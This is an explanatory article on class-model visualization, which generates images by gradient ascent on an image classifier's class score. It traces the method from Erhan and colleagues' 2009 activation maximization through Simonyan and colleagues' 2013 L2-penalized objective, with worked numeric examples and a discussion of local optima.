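# Class-model visualization: images made by gradient ascent on a classifier's class score

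## What is a class score, and how can an image be computed from it?

Class-model visualization turns one output of an image classifier into a picture. An image classifier takes in a photograph and computes a number, the class score, for each class on a fixed list ("bell pepper", "volcano", "school bus"). Its answer is the class with the highest score. To visualize the class "bell pepper", a researcher takes a trained classifier, starts from a blank or random image, and changes the pixels a little at a time so that the "bell pepper" score rises. The resulting class image is a picture of what the classifier has learned to associate with the label. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) was the first paper to apply this procedure to large classifiers of everyday photographs. The procedure came from activation maximization, a more general technique described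 in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2009).

### From pixels to class scores

A digital color photograph is a grid of pixels, each with three whole numbers from 0 to 255 for red, green and blue. A photograph 224 pixels wide and 224 high, a common input size for classifiers in 2013, therefore contains 150,528 numbers. Listed in a row, these numbers form a vector, and changing the image means raising or lowering entries of that vector.

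The simplest classifier multiplies each entry by a weight and adds up the results. Li, Adeli and colleagues (2026), in *Image Classification with Linear Classifiers*, a lecture for Stanford's computer vision course, work through a toy case: an image of four pixels with the values 56, 231, 24 and 2, and three classes, cat, dog and ship. The dog class has the weights 1.5, 1.3, 2.1 and 0, plus a constant of 3.2, so its total is

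1.5 × 56 + 1.3 × 231 + 2.1 × 24 + 0 × 2 + 3.2 = 437.9

The same sum with the other classes' weights gives −96.8 for cat and 60.75 for ship (the slide shows 61.95 because it omits the constant), and the classifier outputs "dog". These totals are the class scores, or logits. The score of class c is written S_c, or S_c(I) when the image I needs to be specified.

A class score has no unit and no natural ceiling, and 437.9 means little until one sets it beside the other two. Classifiers therefore usually pass the scores through a function called the softmax, which turns all of them at once into probabilities that sum to one:

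P_c = exp(S_c) / Σ_k exp(S_k)

Here P_c is the probability of class c, exp is the exponential function, and the sum runs over every class k. For example, scores of 3.2, 5.1 and −1.7 become probabilities of about 0.13, 0.87 and 0.001. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) interprets a logit as the amount of evidence for one class, and a probability as how likely that class is in light of the evidence. Since every score enters the denominator, P_c also depends on the evidence for all the other classes, so Simonyan and colleagues maximized S_c instead.

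### Convolutional networks and ImageNet

One can visualize a linear classifier without gradient ascent. Each class has exactly one weight per pixel value, so one can display the weights of a class as an image. Johnson (2022), in a university lecture, calls this image the template of the class and notes that having only one template per class is a limitation. The template for "horse" has two heads because it has to serve for horses in different poses.

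Convolutional networks overcome the limit by putting layers of computation between the pixels and the scores, but this loses the ready-made template. A filter in such a network is a small grid of weights, say 7 by 7 pixels in three colors. The network slides the filter over the image and computes a weighted sum at each position, which is large where the patch underneath resembles the filter's pattern. These sums form a map of the filter's responses. The network examined in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) has 96 filters in its first layer. The network then replaces negative responses with zero. In some layers it also keeps only the largest response in each small neighborhood, a step called pooling, and evens out the contrast between maps. The next layer applies its own filters to these maps.

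A unit is a place in the network that computes a single number, its activation. In the last few layers, each unit connects to every output of the layer below, with no sliding filters. The top layer has one unit per class, and the activations of these units are the class scores.

All the weights come from training on labeled photographs. Around 2013 these were usually from the ImageNet challenge, an annual competition in object recognition. The training set used from 2012 to 2014 had 1,281,167 images in 1,000 classes, with between 732 and 1,300 images per class (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*). Some classes are very specific, including 120 breeds of dog. For the classification task, each photograph has exactly one label, even if it shows other things, and the object's location is not marked. A network trained on such data can therefore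 learn to use an object's surroundings as well as the object itself. In 2011 the organizers added a separate task in which programs also had to locate the object, to test whether programs had learned its appearance and not just its context.

In 2012 a convolutional network now called AlexNet won the competition with an error rate of 16.4%, against 26.1% for the runner-up. Convolutional networks soon became the standard choice. Zeiler and Fergus complained that there was little insight at the time into how these networks reached their results.

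### Changing the weights, changing the image

The input gradient of a class score S_c, written ∂S_c/∂I, is a vector with one entry for each pixel value in the image I. Each entry is the rate at which S_c changes when that pixel value is raised slightly and the others stay fixed.

For the four-pixel dog score, the input gradient is the row of weights: 1.5, 1.3, 2.1 and 0. Raising the third pixel by one adds 2.1 to the score, while changing the fourth pixel has no effect. Adding the whole gradient to the image changes the pixels to 57.5, 232.3, 26.1 and 2, and raises the dog score from 437.9 to 446.25. Gradient ascent repeats this kind of step.

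A linear classifier has the same input gradient for every image, but the score of a convolutional network is a highly nonlinear function of the pixels, so its gradient changes from image to image. Each gradient describes the score well only near the image where it was computed, so the ascent takes small steps and recomputes the gradient at each one. Backpropagation computes the gradient by starting at the score and working down through the layers to the pixels, calculating at each layer how strongly the score depends on that layer's inputs. One pass gives the gradient for all 150,528 pixel values.

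Backpropagation is better known as a part of training. There the computer takes a photograph with its correct label, measures the error (large when the softmax gives the correct class a low probability), and computes the gradient of the error with respect to the weights. It then shifts the weights slightly so that the error falls, and leaves the photograph as it was. Zeiler and Fergus trained their network in this way for about 12 days on one graphics processor, going through some 1.3 million photographs 70 times. In visualization the weights keep the values they had when training ended, and the image changes. With η for a small step size, the two rules are:

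- Training: weights ← weights − η × ∂(error)/∂(weights)
- Visualization: image ← image + η × ∂S_c/∂(image)

*Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019), a survey of the field, gives the second rule for any unit in a network, with that unit's activation in place of S_c. The procedure does not change the classifier, so the images are evidence about the trained network.

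### Why the upper layers needed another method

Researchers could already view the filters in a network's first layer as pictures. These filters act directly on pixels, so each weight has a position and a color. Erhan and colleagues noted that the pictures tend to show pen strokes when a network has learned from handwritten digits, and edges when it has learned from patches of natural images. AlexNet's 96 first-layer filters are similar. According to *AlexNet and Learned Image Representations*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, they respond to edges at various angles, patterns of various fineness and blobs of contrasting color.

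This stops working at the second layer. A second-layer filter is a grid of weights over the first layer's response maps. It has dozens of channels instead of the three in a printable picture, and they represent amounts of edge and blob rather than red, green and blue. One can still print the weights, but the patterns are hardly understandable, as *A Survey on Understanding, Visualizations, and Explanation of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) illustrates for a second convolutional layer. The weights become harder to interpret with each further layer, and the class score is computed after all of them.

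Zeiler and Fergus argued that without understanding why networks work, people can only build better ones by trial and error. They used their own visualization method, which projects the activations a photograph causes back to its pixels, to find defects in the first two layers of AlexNet. They then reduced the first-layer filters from 11 pixels across to 7 and halved the spacing between filter positions, and the resulting network was more accurate.

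Class scores are also more convenient to visualize than units in the middle of a network because, as Simonyan and colleagues pointed out, a classifier trained on labels has a known output unit for each class. In a network trained without labels, researchers first had to find the relevant unit using a separate set of annotated images. A viewer can therefore compare a class image with the class's name, but has to work out what a middle unit is for from its picture.

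### Searching a dataset or synthesizing an input

Neuroscience offers a model for studying what a unit responds to. In the 1950s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel showed a cat images while recording from single cells in its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired strongly for a bar of light at particular angles and positions. Neuroscientists call such an image the cell's preferred stimulus. An artificial unit's preferred stimulus can be sought in two ways.

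The more obvious way is to search a dataset. One chooses a layer and one of its channels, runs many images through the network, and looks at the patches that produce the strongest responses. Farhadi and Pratt (2026) still teach this method in a university course. Its advantage is that the examples are real photographs, but the viewer has to guess what they have in common. Erhan and colleagues found it unclear how many examples to keep for each unit, how to combine them, and which part of each input caused the response. Nguyen and colleagues illustrate the last problem with a unit that responds to a photograph of a bird on a branch, since the photograph alone doesn't show whether the bird or the branch matters. Zeiler and Fergus found a real case. The nine patches that most activated one of their filters seemed to have little in common, until a projection back to pixels showed that the filter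 was responding to the grass in the background. A dataset may also not contain the images that would activate a unit most.

The alternative is to synthesize the input by gradient ascent, which isn't limited to existing photographs. Olah and colleagues claim that synthesis also separates the things that cause a response from the things that merely accompany those causes. The branch is in the photograph because birds sit on branches, but a branch can appear in a synthesized image only if drawing it raised the activation.

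Nguyen and colleagues' experiment on an image-captioning network supports this. They synthesized images to make the network produce the caption "A bird is sitting on a branch", and got branches and trees without any birds. When they edited the bird out of a real photograph, the network's caption still mentioned one. A search for photographs with that caption would most likely have turned up birds on branches and hidden the problem.

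Synthesis can isolate the causes of the network's output, but these may lie outside the object. If a classifier has learned to treat grass as evidence for a class, grass belongs in the class image. The argument also holds only if nothing except the activation shapes the picture. In practice, unrestrained ascent gives mostly noise, and the restraints that researchers use add content of their own. The birdless branches came from a procedure in which a second network, trained to produce realistic images, generated the pictures, so much of the evidence comes from the test with the edited photograph. Olah and colleagues accept the trade-off. They place the methods on a scale from unrestrained ascent to dataset search, and warn that misleading correlations become more of a risk toward the dataset end.

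Dataset search also offers more variety, since it can show weak and middling responses as well as strong ones, while gradient ascent generally ends in a single extreme example. For one unit, Olah and colleagues first synthesized an image that suggested the tops of dogs' heads. They then synthesized several deliberately different images, which suggested fur texture instead. Photographs from the dataset broadly confirmed that the unit responded to fur texture, and they included a spoon that resembled dog fur in color and texture.

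For class scores, this leaves open how the ascent works in detail, what the resulting images show, why noise comes to dominate them, and which restraints help. It also leaves open why some classifiers yield recognizable images much more easily than others, and whether class images help anyone predict what a classifier will do.

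## How did activation maximization begin in 2009?

Erhan and colleagues at the University of Montreal introduced activation maximization in a June 2009 technical report. They wanted to know what the units in the second and third layers of their networks responded to. The networks had learned without labels from small gray images of handwritten digits and even smaller patches of natural scenes, and did not classify photographs.

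### Networks that learned without labels

According to Erhan and colleagues, nobody knew before 2006 how to efficiently train a densely connected network with many layers. In *A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets*, Hinton, Osindero and Teh (2006) got around the problem by training one layer at a time. Their deep belief network is a stack of simpler models called restricted Boltzmann machines.

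A restricted Boltzmann machine has a layer of visible units, which hold the pixels, and a layer of hidden units. Every visible unit connects to every hidden unit, but units in the same layer do not connect to each other. Each hidden unit adds up the pixels multiplied by its weights and switches on with a probability that rises with the total. The active hidden units then determine, through the same weights, how likely each pixel is to be on. Alternating between these two steps many times produces images typical of the model. Training compares how often a pixel and a hidden unit are on together with real images and after a few alternations, and shifts the weight between them to reduce the difference. After training, the weights stay fixed, and the hidden units' responses to the training images serve as data for the next machine in the stack.

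The Montreal group had its own alternative. An autoencoder turns an image into a list of hidden activations and then rebuilds the image from that list. With enough hidden units it can simply copy the image through and learn nothing. Vincent, Larochelle and colleagues (2008), in *Extracting and Composing Robust Features with Denoising Autoencoders*, therefore damaged each image first, by setting a fixed share of its pixels to zero at random, and trained the network to restore the original:

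y = s(W x̃ + b)

z = s(W′ y + b′)

Here x̃ is the damaged image, y the hidden activations and z the restored image. The sigmoid function s maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the weights W and W′ and the constants b and b′ until z is close to the undamaged image. To fill in missing pixels, the hidden units have to capture how pixels depend on one another. These layers stack too, with each new layer learning from the activations of the one below. Erhan and colleagues used such stacks but turned random pixels black or white instead of zeroing them, since this seemed to suit natural images better.

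Deep belief networks and stacked autoencoders don't need output units with class names, so there may be no label to indicate what a given unit is for. A third-layer unit computes its activation from second-layer units that are also unlabeled. A deep belief network can generate images that give some idea of what it has learned, but a stack of autoencoders has no built-in way to do this. Erhan and colleagues wanted a method that would work on any network whose gradients they could compute.

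### The objective and the norm constraint

They looked for the image that makes a unit respond most strongly, among all images of a given overall size:

x* = arg max h_ij(θ, x), subject to ||x|| = ρ

Here h_ij is the activation of unit i in layer j, meaning the total input to the unit plus its constant, before the sigmoid. The network's weights and constants, written θ, stay fixed. The norm ||x|| is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values, and ρ is a number chosen in advance.

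Without the constraint, the problem may have no solution. A first-layer unit computes a weighted sum of the pixels, so doubling the image doubles the sum, and this can be repeated without limit. With the constraint, the best image for a first-layer unit is the unit's filter, scaled to norm ρ. For example, the "dog" weights in the four-pixel classifier are 1.5, 1.3, 2.1 and 0, which have a norm of about 2.89. If ρ is 10, the best image has the pixel values 5.19, 4.50, 7.27 and 0. Activation maximization therefore reproduces the familiar filter pictures in the first layer, and it also makes pictures for layers whose weights can't be viewed directly. Simonyan and colleagues later replaced the constraint with a penalty on the squared norm.

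For deeper units no formula gives the answer, so Erhan and colleagues used gradient ascent. They started from an image in which every pixel was a random number between 0 and 1, and after every gradient step they rescaled the image to norm ρ:

x ← ρ × x / ||x||

They set ρ to the average norm of the images in the dataset and ended the ascent when the activation had nearly stopped rising. The same step size worked best for all units in a layer, which avoided much of the tuning.

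The constraint fixes the image's norm but lets individual pixels take values that no real image contains, including negative ones. Erhan and colleagues tried keeping the pixels of the digit images between 0 and 1, but this made the results worse. They accepted values outside that range because they wanted something like a filter, which need not be a valid image. Their pictures therefore show how a unit responds to inputs unlike those it learned from.

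### Optimal stimuli before 2009

Maximizing a response at a fixed norm had a precedent. In *Slow feature analysis yields a rich repertoire of complex cell properties*, Berkes and Wiskott (2005) applied the neuroscientists' idea of a preferred stimulus to functions learned by a computer. Their algorithm searched for functions of an image whose output changes as slowly as possible while the view shifts, turns or zooms. These functions behaved much like complex cells in the visual cortex, which respond to a bar at a certain angle even if the bar moves a little.

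Berkes and Wiskott (2006), in *On the analysis and interpretation of inhomogeneous quadratic forms as receptive fields*, then worked out how to find the best stimulus for such a function. Each one has the form

g(x) = ½ xᵀHx + fᵀx + c

where the vector f weights single pixels, the matrix H weights products of pairs of pixels, and c is a constant. Functions this simple need no gradient ascent, since a search over a single number finds the maximum at a given norm. For patches of 16 by 16 pixels, almost every optimal stimulus was a set of parallel stripes that fades out toward the edges, in agreement with recordings from the visual cortex.

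Berkes and Wiskott's analysis also shows that the choice of norm can change the pattern in the image as well as its brightness, which the 2009 report does not discuss. At a very small norm, the single-pixel term dominates and the best stimulus looks like f, while at a very large norm, the pair term dominates and the best stimulus is a different pattern that depends only on H. Berkes and Wiskott usually chose the mean norm of the input images so that the stimulus would be representative of typical input, and Erhan and colleagues did the same. Fixing the norm also affects layout, because stripes that cover more of the image have to be fainter.

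Berkes and Wiskott also warned that an optimal stimulus can be an atypical, artificial input that pushes the function into an unusual state. One sign of this is an output far above the range that ordinary images produce. Other stimuli may then drive the function more often and describe it better, so they called describing a function by its optimal stimulus alone "at least incomplete", though extremely informative in practice. The warning applies at least as strongly to deep networks, which are far less regular than quadratic functions.

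Erhan and colleagues did not cite this work and wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, activation maximization was new. Their contribution was to apply the idea to units deep inside a multilayer network, using a procedure that needs only the gradient.

### What the ascent found

The digits came from an enlarged version of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. It contained 2.5 million images of 28 by 28 pixels, made by randomly stretching and bending the originals. The natural scene dataset contained 100,000 patches of 12 by 12 pixels. On each dataset, the group trained a deep belief network and a stack of denoising autoencoders, both with three hidden layers. For each unit, they ran gradient ascent from nine random images and kept the result with the highest activation.

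Most of the nine starts led to roughly the same pattern and reached similar activations. This surprised Erhan and colleagues, because a third-layer unit's activation is a highly non-convex function of the pixels. Such a function can have many separate peaks, and gradient ascent climbs whichever one is near its starting point. They reasoned that either they had been lucky every time or these functions tended to have a single dominant peak, at least for networks trained on such simple images.

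The patterns became more complicated from layer to layer. For digits, some third-layer units gave shapes that resembled digits but no particular digit. For natural patches, the second and third layers of the autoencoder stack gave corners, among other patterns. The deep belief network's first-layer filters for natural patches lacked the clean, localized edges that the autoencoders had learned, and Erhan and colleagues admitted that they might have dismissed the network as a bad model on that evidence. But its second layer contained both gratings and edge-like patterns.

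A pattern that excites one unit might excite many others too, and would then reveal little about any of them. To test for this, the group fed each unit's optimal pattern back into the network and recorded how strongly every unit responded. They arranged the responses in a square, with patterns as rows and units as columns, and normalized the columns to cancel out units that respond to almost everything. The strongest values lay on the diagonal, where each pattern is paired with its own unit. Normalizing helps the diagonal stand out, but the test is still good evidence that the patterns differ in ways that affect the network's responses. It is weaker evidence about whether a unit's pattern explains its behavior on ordinary digits, which would require comparing the pattern with the digits that do and do not activate the unit.

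### Two rival methods

The report compared activation maximization with two other ways of picturing a unit. One of them, combining filters, was already in use. In *Sparse deep belief net model for visual area V2* (2008), Lee, Ekanadham and Ng pictured a unit as a sum of the lower-layer filters to which it connects most strongly, weighted by those connections. They found contours, corners and junctions in the second layer of a network trained on natural images.

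The method is quick, but someone has to decide how many filters to keep. Erhan and colleagues settled on 100 by eye. It also leaves out the nonlinear step between layers. The effect of this omission shows up in the gradient. Suppose a second-layer unit computes

h = Σ_k v_k × s(w_k · x)

where w_k is the filter of first-layer unit k, v_k is the weight connecting that unit to the second layer, and s is the sigmoid. The gradient with respect to the image is then

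∂h/∂x = Σ_k v_k × s_k × (1 − s_k) × w_k

with s_k short for the first-layer unit's output. Without the factor s_k × (1 − s_k), this is exactly the weighted sum of filters. The factor is 0.25 when a first-layer unit's output is 0.5, but only about 0.01 when the output is 0.99. As long as no first-layer unit is close to fully on or fully off, combining filters therefore gives roughly the direction of a single gradient step. Activation maximization recomputes the factors at every step, so a filter loses influence once its unit has nearly reached its ceiling.

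The other rival method was sampling, which works only for deep belief networks. Hinton and colleagues had built a digit network with ten label units at the top. They kept one label on, let the top layers update each other many times, and ran the result down to the pixels. This produced images of the chosen digit, so pictures of a class made with a network already existed in 2006, though that network was built to generate images. Erhan and colleagues did the same but kept a single hidden unit on instead of a label. They looked at the samples one by one and also averaged them.

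The three methods gave related but visibly different pictures. For digits, the average of the samples almost always looked like one digit or two overlapping digits. Combining filters seemed to recover only parts of what activation maximization found. Erhan and colleagues preferred activation maximization because it gave the sharpest patterns, but they conceded that they had no objective way to compare the methods. Sharpness is a weak argument because a sharp picture can misrepresent a unit as easily as a blurred one.

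### When sampling and maximization agree

Erhan and colleagues used Bayes' rule to work out when sampling and activation maximization should give the same picture. In a deep belief network a hidden unit h is either on (1) or off (0), and a higher activation means a higher probability that it is on. Maximizing the activation is therefore approximately the same as finding the image x with the highest p(h = 1 | x), the probability that the unit is on given the image. Sampling draws images from p(x | h = 1), the distribution of images given that the unit is on. Bayes' rule connects the two:

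p(h = 1 | x) = p(x | h = 1) × p(h = 1) / p(x)

If p(x | h = 1) is concentrated on a single image x⁺, every sample is x⁺, and so is the average of the samples. The right-hand side is zero for every other image, so maximization also finds x⁺. More generally, the two methods give very similar results if p(x | h = 1) is concentrated enough around x⁺ compared with the distribution of images overall.

Otherwise sampling and maximization can produce different images, because maximization divides by p(x), the probability of the image. Imagine a unit that is on for 10% of images. A complete digit makes up 20% of all images and 60% of those for which the unit is on. For an isolated stroke, the figures are 1% and 5%, respectively. Sampling will produce the complete digit twelve times as often as the stroke. But the probability that the unit is on is 0.6 × 0.1 / 0.2 = 0.3 for the digit and 0.05 × 0.1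 / 0.01 = 0.5 for the stroke, so maximization selects the stroke.

The experiments gave roughly this result. Samples looked like training images, while the maximized patterns looked more like parts of images. Erhan and colleagues suggested that the parts may describe a single unit more accurately, since a complete sampled digit also reflects all the other units that helped produce it. That is plausible, but because the objective divides by p(x), it does not favor images that are likely to occur, which became a serious problem with larger images.

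### The limit at 20 by 20 pixels

In the 2009 report, the ascent stopped converging to a single optimum when Erhan and colleagues moved from natural image patches of 12 by 12 pixels to patches of 20 by 20. Sampling failed too, because the samples for one unit fell into many different groups and their average was no longer meaningful. The group suspected that both methods had worked only because digits and tiny patches are simple, and thought it perhaps unrealistic to expect a simple picture of a higher-layer unit as images grew. A 20 by 20 patch has 400 pixel values, while the photographs used with Simonyan and colleagues' generation of classifiers had more than 100,000.

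For cases with several optima, the report offers three options: average the results, keep the one with the highest activation, or show them all. Much of the later work on variety in synthesized images elaborates on the third option. The prediction came only partly true. In a survey ten years later, Nguyen and colleagues noted that ascents from different random images often still end in similar results, even in large classifiers. They also cited a face unit in such a classifier that responded to both human and lion faces. Similar results from many starts are therefore weaker evidence for a single preferred stimulus than they seemed in 2009, because the ascent may keep finding the same one of several.

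Erhan and colleagues thought activation maximization would probably give good visualizations even for large images if it were applied to convolutional versions of deep belief networks, which were just appearing. *Convolutional Deep Belief Networks for Scalable Unsupervised Learning of Hierarchical Representations* (2009), by Lee, Grosse and colleagues, described one that could handle full-sized images, with layers that detected edges, then parts of objects, then objects. Erhan and colleagues also reported similar observations in networks that had been trained further with labels, which suggested that the method might work on classifiers.

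### Looking for a face unit

The next prominent use of the method was on a far larger network, still trained without labels and still not convolutional. Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011), in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, trained an autoencoder with a billion connections on 10 million color images of 200 by 200 pixels, each a frame from a different YouTube video. Training took three days on 1,000 machines. Each unit connected only to a small region of the layer below, but unlike in a convolutional network, units at different positions did not share weights. The group wanted to know whether the network could develop a unit that detects faces without any images labeled as containing faces.

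Le and colleagues still needed labels to find such a unit. They assembled 37,000 test images, 13,026 of faces and the rest of other objects. For every unit, they tried 20 activation thresholds and recorded how well the best one separated faces from the rest. The best unit classified 81.7% of the images correctly. Answering "no face" every time would have scored 64.8%, and the best of 100,000 simple linear filters scored 74%. When they removed images with faces from the training data and trained again, the best unit reached only 72.5%, so the detector depended on having faces in the training data.

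They then visualized the unit by collecting the 48 test images that activated it most and by computing an optimal image under the constraint ||x|| = 1. They took both results as confirmation that the unit had learned the concept of a face. They considered the two methods complementary because the top test images may reflect noise, while the computed image may be only a local optimum. Using new sets of labelled images, they also found a unit for cat faces (74.8% correct) and one for human bodies (76.7%), and computed an image for each.

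Le and colleagues used the labels to choose which unit to visualize but not in the ascent itself, so the face in the computed image is real evidence about the unit. But the image makes the unit look like a better face detector than it is. The unit is wrong on nearly one test image in five, so it responds to many things other than faces or misses many faces, and a single optimal image shows neither kind of error. The image also doesn't show that the unit keeps responding to faces when they are shifted, resized or rotated, which Le and colleagues established in separate tests.

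The search for the right unit also limited which concepts the method could cover. Le and colleagues needed a labelled test set for each concept, and they reported on three.

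## How does gradient ascent on a class score work?

In December 2013, Simonyan and colleagues computed class images for a classifier with 1,000 output units. Each unit already had a class name, so they didn't need a search like the one for the face unit. They kept activation maximization's gradient ascent on the pixels, but replaced the fixed norm with a penalty and started from a blank image instead of a random one.

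### The objective

For a class c, Simonyan and colleagues looked for the image

I* = arg max S_c(I) − λ||I||²

The first term is the class score before the softmax. The second term is the L2 penalty, where ||I||² is the sum of all squared pixel values and λ is a positive number that sets the penalty's weight. A pixel value of 10 adds 100λ to the penalty and a value of 20 adds 400λ, so the penalty affects extreme values disproportionately.

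Like the fixed norm, the penalty keeps the image's pixel values from growing without limit. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2015), in *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, point out that such a limit matters most in a network without normalization layers (layers that even out contrast), where widening the range of pixel values increases the activations by the same factor. Doubling the pixel values quadruples the penalty, so beyond a certain point, extra contrast raises the penalty more than it raises the score.

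### The network and the starting image

Simonyan and colleagues ran all the experiments on a single convolutional network, which they had trained on the 1.2 million images of the 2013 ImageNet challenge. It had five convolutional layers, with 64 filters in the first and 256 in each of the others, followed by fully connected layers, the last of which computed the 1,000 class scores. It was similar to AlexNet but narrower. During training, the group also blanked out random parts of the images.

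The classifier used to make the class images was strong for 2013, but its highest-scoring class was wrong for 39.7% of the challenge's validation photographs (the top-1 error). The correct class was missing from its five highest-scoring classes for 17.7% of the photographs (the top-5 error). A single AlexNet had a top-1 error of 40.7% and a top-5 error of 18.2%.

The ascent started from the zero image, in which every pixel value is 0. The group had trained the network on zero-centered images, so 0 represents the average of the training photographs rather than black. To display the result of the ascent, they added the training set's mean image to it. If the average red value at some position is 120 and the ascent ends at +30 there, the picture shows 150. The penalty therefore measures how far an image departs from the average photograph, and a pixel that the ascent doesn't change keeps its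 average color. The 2013 paper specifies the zero image, but Mahendran and Vedaldi's paper, which shares Vedaldi as an author, describes the 2013 ascent as starting from random noise.

The 2013 paper doesn't report λ, the step size or the number of steps, so readers can repeat the method but not reproduce the exact images. It also doesn't report the probabilities that the network assigned to the finished images. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) noticed this omission in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* and repeated the experiment on another network with some changes, including maximizing P_c instead of S_c. With an L2 penalty, their images received an average probability of 98.6% for the intended class. This suggests that the 2013 images could also have received high probabilities, but it doesn't confirm that they did, because the network and the objective were different.

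### One step of the ascent

Gradient ascent needs the gradient of the whole objective. Write ∇S_c(I) for the input gradient of the class score at the image I. For a single pixel value x, the penalty is λx², which grows at the rate 2λx. The gradient of the objective is therefore ∇S_c(I) − 2λI, and a step of size η is

I ← I + η × (∇S_c(I) − 2λI)

Collecting the two terms that contain I gives

I ← (1 − 2ηλ) × I + η × ∇S_c(I)

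Each step shrinks the whole image toward zero by a fixed proportion and then adds a small multiple of the input gradient. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.05, for example, the shrinkage multiplies every pixel by 0.99. If a pixel's gradient drops to zero and stays there, the pixel fades to about 37% of its value after 100 steps. 2ηλ should be less than 1, because a value above 1 makes the shrinkage reverse the sign of every pixel.

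The same algebra is commonly applied to the weights when training networks. *Weight Decay*, a section of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, derives it for a penalty on squared weights and explains that the name comes from this shrinkage. A warning in the section also applies to images. Subtracting a penalty and shrinking by a fixed factor are identical for plain gradient steps, but not for adaptive optimizers such as Adam, which adjust the step size for each number separately.

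Later programs often omit λ and specify the shrinkage directly. In *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015) take a gradient step and then multiply the image by 1 − γ, where γ is a small decay rate. They describe this as the regularization that Simonyan and colleagues used. When γ is small, it makes little difference whether the shrinkage comes before or after the gradient step.

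Matching γ to 2ηλ gives λ = γ / (2η), so lowering the step size η while keeping the decay γ fixed strengthens the penalty. If γ stays at 0.01 and the step size drops from 1 to 0.1, the implied λ rises from 0.005 to 0.05, making the penalty ten times as strong. *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* reports that lowering the step size with the decay fixed gave an objective with far more regularization, and many classes never reached a probability of 99%.

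### Where the ascent comes to rest

The image stops changing when the gradient of the objective is zero, which means that ∇S_c(I*) = 2λI*. Dividing by 2λ gives

I* = ∇S_c(I*) / (2λ)

A finished class image is therefore a scaled copy of its own input gradient. A pixel is far above the average color where raising it would still increase the score steeply, far below it where lowering it would, and at the average where small changes don't affect the score. Any roughness in the gradient also appears in the image, which becomes important when noise is present.

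For a linear classifier, the gradient is always the class's weight vector, w_c, so the condition gives the answer immediately:

I* = w_c / (2λ)

This is the class's template from the first section, scaled by 1/(2λ). A larger λ makes the template fainter but leaves its pattern unchanged.

Suppose a classifier takes a two-pixel image and its score is S = 3x₁ − x₂, so the weights are (3, −1), and let λ = 0.5 and η = 0.5. The shrinkage factor is 1 − 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, so each step halves both pixel values and then adds (1.5, −0.5).

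| Step | Image with penalty | Score | Score minus penalty | Image without penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| 1 | (1.5, −0.5) | 5 | 3.75 | (1.5, −0.5) | 5 |
| 2 | (2.25, −0.75) | 7.5 | 4.69 | (3, −1) | 10 |
| 3 | (2.625, −0.875) | 8.75 | 4.92 | (4.5, −1.5) | 15 |
| Limit | (3, −1) | 10 | 5 | none | none |

With the penalty, each step moves the image half of the remaining distance to (3, −1), which is w_c / (2λ). Increasing the contrast beyond that point would add more to the penalty than to the score. For example, raising x₁ from 3 to 3.1 would add 0.3 to the score but 0.305 to the penalty. Without the penalty, every step adds (1.5, −0.5) to the image and 5 points to the score, so after 100 steps the image is (150, −50) and the score is 500. The ratio between the two pixels is the same in both runs, so in a linear classifier the penalty affects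 only the strength of the pattern.

### The penalty and the fixed norm of 2009

Some later work kept the fixed norm ρ of Erhan and colleagues. For example, *Visualization Regularizers for Neural Network based Image Recognition* (2016) sets ρ to one.

The image I* that is best under the penalty is also best under the 2009 constraint when ρ is set to the norm of I*. Any other image with that norm has the same penalty, so if it had a higher score, it would have been the best image under the penalty instead. In the two-pixel example, λ = 0.5 corresponds to ρ = √10, or about 3.16. For the four-pixel dog score, a penalty with λ of about 0.144 gives the same template, with norm 10, as the constraint.

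The reverse doesn't always hold, because some constrained solutions have no matching λ, as with Berkes and Wiskott's quadratic functions. Doubling a large image roughly quadruples both the output of such a function and the penalty, so a weak penalty can fail to stop the ascent, while a fixed norm always stops it. This is less of a risk with class scores because they grow at most roughly in proportion to the image.

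In practice, the main difference is what the researcher has to choose. One can set ρ by measuring real images, as Erhan and colleagues did. λ has no such natural value, because it weighs the size of the image against the score, and scores can have very different ranges. Mahendran and Vedaldi ran into this problem when they compared several networks. They divided each activation by the highest value that unit reached on the ImageNet validation photographs, which let them use the same settings throughout. Without such a correction, a linear class with weights twice as large as another's gets an image with twice the contrast, even if the two patterns are equally good evidence for their classes. The relative contrast of two class images is therefore a poor measure of how well the network has learned the two classes.

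### What changes in a nonlinear network

In a convolutional network, the gradient depends on the image, so the formula I* = ∇S_c(I*) / (2λ) has the unknown image on both sides and can no longer be solved in one step. We can still use it to test whether an ascent has finished, by comparing the image with the score's gradient at that image divided by 2λ.

Apart from its normalization layers, a network like AlexNet behaves exactly like a linear classifier as long as the same units stay active and the same positions supply the largest values in each pooling step. Within such a region of images, the network has a single template w, and gradient ascent moves the image toward w / (2λ). On the way, the image usually crosses into other regions, where some units have switched on or off and the template is different. The ascent converges when the point it is moving toward lies inside the current region.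 This can be true of several regions, and each then has its own local optimum.

Pooling alone is enough to produce this. Take a class with two templates, and let the score be the larger of the two matches:

S = max(3x₁ − x₂, −x₁ + 2x₂)

With λ = 0.5 as before, an ascent that starts at (1, 0) follows the first template and ends at (3, −1), where the score is 10. An ascent that starts at (0, 1) follows the second template and ends at (−1, 2), where the score is only 5. Any small change to that image lowers the objective, so the ascent cannot reach the better solution. At (0, 0) the two templates are tied, and the result depends on how the program breaks the tie.

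Simonyan and colleagues described their result as a locally optimal image. Starting from a zero image makes the procedure repeatable, but it shows at most one of the local optima for each class. *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* started each ascent from the ImageNet mean plus a little random noise, to break the symmetry of the blank start. The noise had a standard deviation of 1/255 of the pixel range, or about one brightness level out of 256. Different draws of this nearly invisible noise led to different local optima for the same class.

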